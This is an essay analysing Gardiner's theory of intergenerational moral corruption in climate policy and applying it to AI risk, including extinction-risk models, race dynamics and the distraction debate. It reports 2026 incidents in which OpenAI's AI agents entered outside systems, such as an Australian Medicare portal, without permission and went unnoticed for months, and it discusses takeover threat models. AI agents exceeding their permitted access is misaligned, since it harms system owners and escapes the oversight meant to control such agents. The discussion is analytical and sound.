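Gardiner calls his analysis "a bold hypothesis that could have been falsified by events". The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) 2025 report on the gap between promised and necessary emissions cuts challenges this hypothesis. Although UNEP found that global emissions reached a new high in 2024, 2.3 per cent above the year before, and that even a path to 2°C would now require a 35 per cent cut by 2035, it wrote that it would be wrong to see this as a failure of the Paris Agreement. It cited lower projections of future emissions, progress on net-zero pledges, better governance and the rapid spread of renewable energy.

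Gardiner compares this to a coach who says before the season that his team is unstoppable, misses the playoffs by a long way, and then claims credit for beating a couple of weak opponents. He thinks an agreement should be judged by its own aim of preventing dangerous warming. He also complains that UNEP's main graph makes current policies look like the worst remaining possibility, even though governments could abandon them and expand fossil fuels.

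His remaining answer is that he always expected limited progress, in the form of shadow solutions. This is consistent with his earlier work, but it makes his account hard to refute, since even very large programmes fit it if they mainly benefit people now alive.

Gardiner's past success is also weaker evidence for his account than he suggests. Suppose that in 2000 an optimist about the UN process gave weak progress a 20 per cent chance, while Shahar and Schmidtz's account implied 80 per cent and Gardiner's 90 per cent. The weak progress that followed favours Gardiner over the optimist by 4.5 to 1, but over Shahar and Schmidtz by only 9 to 8. The optimists were wrong, but a quarter-century of disappointing treaties is only slight evidence for Gardiner's account over Shahar and Schmidtz's.

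Gardiner suggests a comparison that would allow a sharper test. He says critics should compare climate policy with what leaders would do if they aimed to protect older generations, especially the elite, while appearing to make progress. Someone would have to estimate that level of action in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tonne of carbon dioxide does £30 of damage to people now alive and £200 to people not yet born. Governments that cared only about the living would agree to cuts costing up to £30 a tonne. If governments regularly paid £100 a tonne, and neither cleaner air nor energy security explained the difference, they would be acting for people not yet born. Gardiner would then be wrong about them, even if warming still passed 2°C.

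Moral corruption needs a separate test from buck-passing, because a generation could pass burdens on to later ones and be frank about it. If leaders told voters that they had chosen cheap energy over their great-grandchildren's safety, and the voters approved without offering excuses, there would be buck-passing but little corruption. Gardiner thinks the threat of corruption is especially persistent between generations, so the excuses should be worse there. It would also count against him if people made equally bad excuses about equally expensive problems whose victims were alive and able to object.

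UNEP's conduct is mixed evidence for the charge of moral corruption. Gardiner had criticised analysts for treating a 50 or 66 per cent chance of success as good enough. In 2025 UNEP added a 90 per cent estimate to its main graph, which shows that current policies leave a one in ten chance of more than 3.3°C of warming. Gardiner calls this a major ethical improvement, though UNEP does not explain the change and may not have dealt with his other criticisms. UNEP also went too far when it called the agreement's importance "indisputable". But it titled its report *Off Target* and made its main graph more alarming, so it does not seem to be ignoring correction, and the charge against it is weak on the fourth condition.

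### Different causes, different remedies

Gardiner bases his remedy on an old idea in political theory, that people delegate responsibilities to institutions. Individuals can properly carry out some duties, such as keeping order, only together, so they authorise a government to act for them. If the government fails, the responsibility returns to them. Gardiner imagines a terrorist attack that wipes out San Francisco's security forces. The city, state and federal governments ought to restore order. If they all failed, someone in Sacramento would still have a duty to press them to act or help set up something better, though it would rarely make sense for her to patrol the streets herself.

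On this view, either citizens have delegated responsibility for the climate to national governments, which have failed, or they have never properly delegated it to anyone. Di Paola had asked where citizens' original responsibility comes from, since a failed delegation does not seem enough to create it. Gardiner answered in 2017 that people have it simply because they are moral agents, but he did not defend this view.

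He concludes that people should call for a global constitutional convention focused on future generations, something like the 1787 Philadelphia meeting that produced the US constitution. Representatives would work out which institutions could protect future generations, and these need not include a world government. He also rejects the claim that the convention would be undemocratic. He argues that if most people care about their successors and existing institutions ignore that concern, the present system thwarts the public's will.

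Critics doubt that the plan is practical. They object that it would take too long, but Gardiner replies that the Philadelphia convention lasted only a few months and the constitution it drafted took effect within a few years. However, the American states had recently fought a war on the same side and already had a common congress. Shahar and Schmidtz add that the UN Charter already forbids the use of force against another state's territory, but Russia invaded Ukraine anyway. They doubt that a global constitution would do better at making great powers control their emissions.

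Gardiner's paradox of political inertia is a more awkward problem for him. People alive today would choose the delegates, and a generation that is good at writing weak treaties could write a weak constitution and call it a success. The convention looks most promising if he is right that obliviousness is the main cause of inaction, because it would then give people a way to act on a concern they already have. The success of binding votes in the intergenerational game gives this some support. If most people are ruthless, they will have little reason to call a convention or obey its decisions.

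In *Climate Policy After Paris*, Bourban thinks the remaining carbon budget is too small to wait for institutional reform, so he would concentrate on action by states, regions and cities. Gardiner replies that cities, businesses and universities have been trying this for decades while emissions stayed far off course, and that people can pursue both institutional reform and local action. He is right that slow progress counts against both, though local efforts can begin without a global agreement.

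Shahar and Schmidtz put their hopes in invention and local reform. The share of people living in extreme poverty fell from over 43 per cent in 1972 to under 10 per cent today, and they credit this mainly to growth, trade and medical advances that followed no global plan. A great advantage of their approach is that it works even with selfish people, who will buy clean energy once it is the better product. But people who escape poverty gain from their own efforts, whereas nobody now alive gains from preventing a flood in 2250. Where the clean option still costs more, as with the old coal plant, somebody has to accept a loss or make others accept it.

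Fritsch wants to bring energy resources and infrastructure into social ownership, as one of several steps. This would weaken a powerful lobby and let citizens decide on investments that companies now make for profit. But the citizens deciding would all be alive today, and they might want cheap coal as much as shareholders do. The reform would therefore help most if companies are holding back a public that wants to act, and much less if both want the same thing. Fritsch says the reform would not be enough on its own, and he would combine it with institutions for future generations.

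Di Paola's remedy is for an individual to resolve to live differently, for whatever reason appeals to her, and to keep to it regardless of what other people do. His example is growing food in an urban garden instead of buying imports at the mall. He thinks people's motives come partly from what they do every day, so a new practice could gradually make them care about more distant times and places.

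Vegetable gardens will not replace many coal plants, and Gardiner thinks that personal behaviour is usually the wrong place to tackle such a problem. A resolve about political conduct could be more useful. Suppose a resident of the town decides in January, after reading the hydrologist's report, to vote for the £350 levy in May and to disregard any second thoughts she has while the mayor is speaking. She would have some protection at a moment when her judgement is likely to be swayed, and she could still change her mind if the hydrologist revised the forecast.

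## Does AI risk present the same temptation?

Artificial intelligence is one of Gardiner's candidates for a perfect moral storm. Like fossil fuels, AI offers benefits now and may cause severe harm later. But in the Pure Intergenerational Problem, people die before their choices cause harm, whereas many of those now building AI expect to be alive when it becomes most dangerous. If AI caused human extinction, there would also be no later generation to suffer the harm.

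### Comparing AI with the climate

A company that releases a more capable AI system can earn money from it within months, and its customers may get cheaper software or better medical research almost as quickly. The systems that might cause a catastrophe would come later. Safety work takes time and money now, but its benefits come mainly when those later systems arrive. In Gardiner's terms, AI products are largely front-loaded goods, while safety research is a back-loaded good.

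The effects of AI are dispersed, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm people everywhere. Agency is fragmented too, though less than for the climate, because only a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI, while billions of people burn fossil fuel. Even so, Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody fully controls when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive, and that any developer's lead is only a few months. Institutions are also weak, since no international body can reliably stop a state or company from building a dangerous system. Bostrom warns that an agreed pause could create a prisoner's dilemma in which some countries carry on in secret.

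How closely AI fits the intergenerational pattern depends on how a catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes a collapse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related danger, in which disinformation, unemployment and the spread of weapons worsen one another. Some of this harm would result from many people's actions without anyone intending it.

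An accumulative catastrophe could easily involve buck-passing. Each set of leaders could take the benefits of AI and leave their successors a slightly more fragile society, much as each generation leaves a warmer climate. A decisive catastrophe could happen only once, and might kill the people who took the benefits along with everyone else. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He therefore has a selfish reason to be cautious about AI, which nobody alive today has about the sea level in 2300.

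### How soon could it happen?

The selfish reason is weaker if dangerous AI is a long way off, and forecasters disagree about whether it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

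The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. In 2050, a minister who is 45 now would be 69, and one who is 70 now would be 94.

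Some people expect AGI much sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the same panel's earlier forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence. Forecasters also change their dates from year to year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that only one forecaster in its group moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

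The 2026 panel may itself have been too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI to reach 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

All these dates concern what AI can do, and a disaster could come earlier, decades later or never. Leaders who take large risks endanger themselves if the shorter forecasts are right. But if the longer ones are right, and especially if harm builds up slowly, an older leader could enjoy most of the benefits and miss most of the danger.

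### When nobody is left to complain

A flood in 2250 will have victims, but if AI killed everyone in 2040, the people who would have been alive in 2250 would never exist. Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and on that view, preventing possible people from existing does not wrong them. The non-identity problem is less extreme because the later people in it do exist.

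On this view, causing extinction would still be a terrible wrong because it would kill more than eight billion living people, but the lost future would not count. According to The New York Review of Books, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greater moral difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's whole future. Someone who thinks every wrong needs a victim would side with the majority, since nearly all the possible victims die in both wars.

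This disagreement matters less for catastrophes that leave survivors. Bales also counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. People born under it would suffer from it and could complain, although the non-identity problem might complicate their complaint.

### How much risk is worth taking?

Counting the losses of future people can greatly lower the extinction risk at which AI's expected gains and losses balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that present people gain 1 if AI goes well and lose 3 if it ends in extinction. If the risk of extinction is *p*, they break even when (1 − *p*) × 1 = *p* × 3, so *p* is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If future people also lose 96 from extinction, the total loss is 99 and the break-even risk falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent.

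At any risk between 1 and 25 per cent, a selfish generation would go ahead, but a generation that counted everyone equally would not. At 10 per cent, for example, present people would gain 0.6 on average, while future people would lose 9.6.

The example assumes that AI either goes well or kills everyone, that nobody gains or loses if people never build it, and that only the average result matters. It also assumes that future people gain nothing if AI goes well. That last assumption is the least plausible, because an AI that cured diseases would presumably cure them for later people as well. If future people do gain, the break-even risk rises quickly:

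| Future people's gain if AI goes well | Break-even risk, counting everyone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 32 | 25% |
| 96 | 49% |

If future people stand to gain 32 or lose 96, their ratio of gain to loss is the same as that of present people, who stand to gain 1 or lose 3, so counting future people doesn't change the acceptable risk. If future people stand to gain more than 32, concern for them is a reason to accept more risk than present people would accept for themselves.

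### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when faster economic growth would justify a risk of extinction. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. For an average American he puts these at $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If growth is 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit is 5, which the ratio already exceeds, so they should not start.

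How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years. If they survived, they would be 55 times as rich, but they would have run a one in three risk of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration.

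Population size and the discount rate both cancel out in this model because everyone shares in the gains as well as the losses. The same happens in the example above when future people stand to gain 32.

Jones's second model involves a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and it may also halve the death rate. The highest acceptable risk again depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ:

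| How fast extra consumption loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference in the model because extra years, unlike extra money, don't lose value as they add up. Cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

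Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. Jones considers an extreme case in which successful AI makes consumption infinite, with γ at 2. If AI does not affect the death rate, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI halves the death rate, less discounting raises it from 30 to 91 per cent. In a simpler case from Jones, where the number of births stays constant and lifespans double, a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. This is close to the 49 per cent in the example above, where future people could gain as much as they could lose.

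These models leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. They also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution.

### Bostrom's models for people now alive

Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

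He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about 1,400 years. Launching at once increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for extinction risks of up to 97 per cent. If AI extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

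The 97 per cent figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's other models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay is about eight months. A full year's delay would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gains and losses from waiting nearly balance. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting does more good and the best delay is 9.4 years.

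The best delay also depends on whose survival counts. Applying Bostrom's formula to other cases, again with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, gives very different answers:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly chance of dying without AI | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 10% | None | 20% |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
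| A child with 70 years left | 1.4% | 5.4 years | 11% |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

The yearly risk of 0.1 per cent for humanity is invented, and the calculation assumes that successful AI would remove nearly all of it. But humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is surely much lower than a person's risk of dying, so humanity loses much less by waiting. Binder (2021) likewise concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should. People alive today may therefore be tempted to launch too early, even if AI would eventually benefit everyone, including future people.

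Changing Bostrom's assumptions could change these delays considerably. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety never improves. His basic model favours an immediate launch, but if people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, it is best never to launch. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again.

He sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when they could study the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do harm. He also describes a temptation to wait too long. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer another few decades of delay, and those who die in the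 meantime never benefit.

### Buck-passing or an ethical view?

Someone who accepts a higher risk because she counts only living people is not necessarily selfish, since she may care as much about a dying stranger as about herself. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that some very altruistic people sincerely hold such views and doubt that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do while existing people suffer.

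Another reader objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, people with 40 years left should accept a 95 per cent risk of extinction for a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, because 5 per cent of 1,400 is 70. If people in 1800 had taken that gamble, very probably nobody would be alive today. The reader also imagined a world where everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, though no living person's welfare would suffer.

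Bostrom replied that governments do little for future people and may leave them worse off by running up debts. He also defended working out what follows from a position as standard philosophical practice. His reply about governments is weak, because a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. The infertility case is a serious problem for a view that counts only living people's welfare. It is easier to answer if the view also counts their wishes, since many living people want humanity to continue.

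The comparison with surgery is also limited because a patient chooses the operation for herself, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including children who would benefit from a delay. Bostrom answers that people can compare the consequences without first settling who should decide. That is true, but good expected consequences would not entitle anyone to launch without consent, any more than a good prognosis entitles a surgeon to operate without it.

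Whether the view becomes an excuse depends on how consistently someone holds it. An investor who counts only living people when she discusses extinction, but cites billions of future beneficiaries when she asks for a subsidy, is choosing whichever standard suits her. Someone who quotes Bostrom's 97 per cent but never mentions the delays of several years in the same paper is guilty of selective attention. Anyone who wants to hurry because, as Bostrom notes, 170,000 people die every day should also support cheaper ways to prevent those deaths.

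A person who passes all these tests has an ethical view that others can dispute. She would be passing the buck if she believed that future people mattered but took the gamble at their expense anyway.

### Competition and profit

People alive today have strong selfish reasons to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value an American life, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for uncertainty about how much risk the money could remove, he finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. The average justified spending across his simulations is over 8 per cent. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue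 that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones thinks society is very likely spending too little on reducing AI risk. If so, passing burdens to later generations cannot fully explain the underspending, because even a selfish generation would spend more for its own sake if it understood the risk.

The commons problem can explain some of the shortfall. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $10,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $3.4 trillion in total, but only $50 million to the company's 5,000 employees. Even directors who fully valued their employees' lives would be spending twenty times what the measure was worth to those employees, and they might lose customers to a rival that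 skipped it.

If a decisive catastrophe would come within a few decades, most of the people who would benefit from the measure are alive now. They can vote for a law that makes every company adopt it, and governments in competing countries can punish one another for breaking an agreement. Mutual coercion therefore has a much better chance of working here than between generations that never meet.

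Profit can also tempt people who expect to face the danger themselves. In the example above, the average person would either gain 1 from successful AI or lose 3, and so breaks even at a risk of 25 per cent. A founder who would either gain 9 or lose 3 breaks even at 75 per cent. Bostrom mentions that some people might also want AI sooner for glory or influence.

Gardiner's account of how people reason conveniently therefore applies to AI more easily than his explanation of why they want to. Where harm builds up slowly, leaders may still be tempted to leave it to their successors, and older people have less to lose by hurrying. But if a catastrophe could come soon, the temptation must come largely from competition, profit or the hope of a longer life, and people would need different excuses. A founder who expected to die in the same disaster could not reassure herself by deciding that future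 people have only a weak claim on her. She would have to believe that the danger was small, or that someone else would build the system anyway.

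## Which of the mechanisms can be seen in the debate about AI risk?

Gardiner names AI as a candidate for a perfect moral storm, but his work on moral corruption does not apply his list of mechanisms to it. Kaas (2024) comes closest to doing so in *The perfect technological storm*. He warns of "moral complacency", in which people give up responsibility for decisions they make with the help of machines. They do so because they cannot see how the machines work, trust them too much and are unsure who should answer for the results. But Kaas is writing about the use of AI, while the fiercest disputes are about whether to build systems that might kill everyone.

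Applying Gardiner's mechanisms to those disputes requires evidence from the disputes themselves. A charge is shown if public records establish it, plausible if the records fit both the charge and an innocent explanation, and unsupported if it rests on little more than suspicion.

In the debate about AI risk, people on both sides suspect that bias shapes the other's views. Of the speakers whose arguments are catalogued in *Why They Disagree* (2025), six argue that complacency and denial are delaying safety work. Two say that fiction and culture have conditioned the public to fear AI, and one traces talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. These explanations don't settle whether the risk is real, because people can be right about AI even if complacency or anxiety influenced their views.

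### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics have long accused people who warn of extinction of drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the same charge in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support and not much about politics or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that such speculation hinders regulators who need to deal with present harms.

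Their review is good evidence about the quality of those papers but much weaker evidence that regulators have been distracted, because poor papers might have no effect on them. They do give examples of political influence. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in 2023, and a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made companies responsible for catastrophic harm from models that did not yet exist. But to show distraction, they would need a case in which officials neglected bias or deepfakes because they were focused on extinction risk.

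Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that attention is not a fixed quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers publish 80 articles a year on AI's present harms and 20 on extinction, and a famous warning then raises the number on extinction to 70. If editors will print only 100 articles on AI's dangers, the number on present harms falls to 30. But if the warning interests readers in the whole subject and the total grows to 160, the number on present harms rises to 90.

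Häggström cites two preliminary pieces of evidence that the second outcome is closer to the truth. Work on present harms seems to have gained attention and resources in the months after two widely reported open letters about AI risk in spring 2023, though much else happened in AI that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support action on present harms. Häggström, who discloses that he belongs to the safety camp, also reports that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms.

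*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far. It reports three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

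If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first study to ask | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

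Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest study, which had 4,800 participants. The extinction headlines did, as intended, raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five.

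If Hoes had a bias, it was probably against the people her results helped. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on her paper, complains that she announced it with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom".

The experiments do not support the charge that talk of extinction distracts the public. They did not test whether it distracts institutions, and there is not yet evidence that it does. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has to choose which bill to debate first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell although people stayed as worried about it as before, and something similar could happen in the AI debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators'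 attention.

The opposite charge, that moral corruption leads people to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, deserves the same scrutiny. The *Nature* editorial openly tells people to stop discussing that risk and discuss others. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects to this way of dismissing the question. If the risk is real, the editors' advice could do great harm. But they believed it was speculative, and many of the people who make this argument spend their careers on the harms they want others to notice. Someone who only wanted to avoid the subject of extinction would be unlikely to do that, so the charge of corruption is unsupported here too.

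### The race between states

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the Trump administration has long favoured light regulation to let AI companies move quickly, on the grounds that China will otherwise get ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a related argument in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that deciding not to build AI either loses its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

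The competition to develop AI is real, but people who describe it as a race may leave out reasons not to race. One such reason is that racing makes accidents more likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as an AI risk because developers and states in a race may release unsafe systems.

An example with invented numbers shows what this omission hides. Suppose two countries can each race or slow down. Each values leading at +10, being behind at −10 and an accident at −100. The chance of an accident is 20 per cent if both race, 12 per cent if only one does and 5 per cent if neither does.

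| What one country can expect | Counting only who leads | Counting accidents too |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 | −20 |
| Both slow down | 0 | −5 |
| It slows down alone | −10 | −22 |
| It races alone | +10 | −2 |

In both columns, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so those who say it would be a mistake to stop alone are right. But someone who reads only the first column will see no point in an agreement, because each country gets 0 whether they both race or both slow down. In the second column, an agreement is worth 15 to each country.

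A politician who mentions only China's progress in AI leaves out the main reason for talking to China. The commons model of climate change has the opposite problem, but it at least shows why countries should want a treaty.

Amodei's essay proposes a series of increasingly strict agreements with rival governments. The first would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Next would come shared tests before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and finally a general pause. He thinks that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He may be wrong, but he considers both the benefits and the costs of slowing down.

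Officials who cite the race as a reason for leaving companies alone, and say little about accidents, could plausibly be accused of selective attention. But they may have concluded in good faith that no agreement with China would hold. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who has no stake in the race, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" at present. An official who thinks so could still support shared accident reporting, or domestic rules that slow companies only slightly, and would be harder to excuse for opposing even those.

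Researchers who stress extinction also leave things out. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on existential risk seldom discuss who owns the computers or profits from the models. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) goes further and alleges that institutes studying AI hazards help the industry by spreading speculation about its products. But leaving out corporate power does not obviously help anyone excuse inaction, since a fuller account of the companies' incentives would usually strengthen the case for restraint. The omission may simply reflect what philosophers and computer scientists know how to write about.

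### What changed when the evidence got worse?

Complacency is hard to tell from reasonable confidence until something goes wrong, and much went wrong in 2026. OpenAI found that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had entered outside computer systems without permission. It disclosed six incidents in mid-September. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The six reports were the first under a new framework for public disclosure, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

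*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical", though it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

OpenAI failed to notice critical incidents for months, which suggests it was relying on inadequate safeguards and monitoring. In partial defense, the company was searching through billions of test and training runs, and it found some of the incidents because it went back to look. Complacency plausibly describes its conduct in the first half of the year but fits the autumn less well, because a complacent company would not have kept looking and then published what it found.

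On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down, warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of lasting access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

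These are changes in conduct, or at least promises to change. But Amodei says progress "will still seem fast", and Altman says only that it should be slower than it otherwise could be. Such promises are hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without them. A company could make its promise more credible by announcing a figure in advance, such as a minimum number of months between finishing a model and releasing it.

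Governments also responded differently to the same news. Australia, whose Medicare statistics portal was among the systems that OpenAI's agents entered, set up a taskforce and a rapid review. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, pointed out to Huamani and Chan that people accept serious failures from AI but not crashes from commercial airlines. Many officials are plausibly complacent in this sense, though some may think the failures so far have been too minor to justify strict rules.

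Trump's remark is closer to unreasonable doubt. He dismissed the warnings as coming from hostile people, which is a poor reason for doubt because several of the loudest came from company heads who would lose money by slowing down. Still, warnings can be exaggerated whoever makes them, and one remark does not show what evidence he would accept.

El Louadi (2025) is a more careful sceptic. His *Humanity in the Age of AI* examines two works from 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he reads as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. In their argument, AI rapidly improves itself (an intelligence explosion), becomes superintelligent and then develops lethal goals. El Louadi rejects this argument because none of these preconditions had appeared.

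This is a fair reply to someone who says "almost certainly", but a much weaker one to someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent, the median estimate in a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite. An intelligence explosion is also supposed to be fast, so some of the preconditions might appear only shortly before the catastrophe. Waiting for one to appear could leave too little time to act.

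That makes El Louadi's argument incomplete, but it does not make him corrupt, because he wrote in November 2025 and could not have considered evidence from the following summer. Someone who repeated his argument today without considering what the agents did in 2026, or why company heads now want limits on self-improving AI, could plausibly be accused of unreasonable doubt.

The same test applies to people who warn about AI. If Amodei's six months pass without incident, that will not prove him wrong, because he gave only the earliest date. But someone who keeps saying that disaster may be six months away, and never says what would change his mind, has also protected his belief from evidence.

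Delusion requires a belief that is both false and comforting, and clear examples are scarce. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that if AI wiped out humanity, it would probably do so for some higher purpose, so this would be less bad than extinction by disease. Häggström also reports the AI researcher Andrew Critch's claim that a small share of AI professionals find it fairer, or less upsetting, if everybody dies together. Such thoughts could easily comfort someone whose work might contribute to human extinction. Yet the usual argument for AI risk is that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one, so there is little reason to expect a higher purpose. Delusion is a plausible explanation for the views of a few individuals, but it is unsupported as an explanation of how companies or governments behave.

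### Ninety-two days in Australia

Outsiders mostly learn how dangerous an AI system is from the company that built it. The company may be the most competent judge, since it has the records and the engineers. But it is not independent, because it may lose customers or have to delay a release if the result is bad. When governments let the company decide what to report and when, they risk unwarranted deference.

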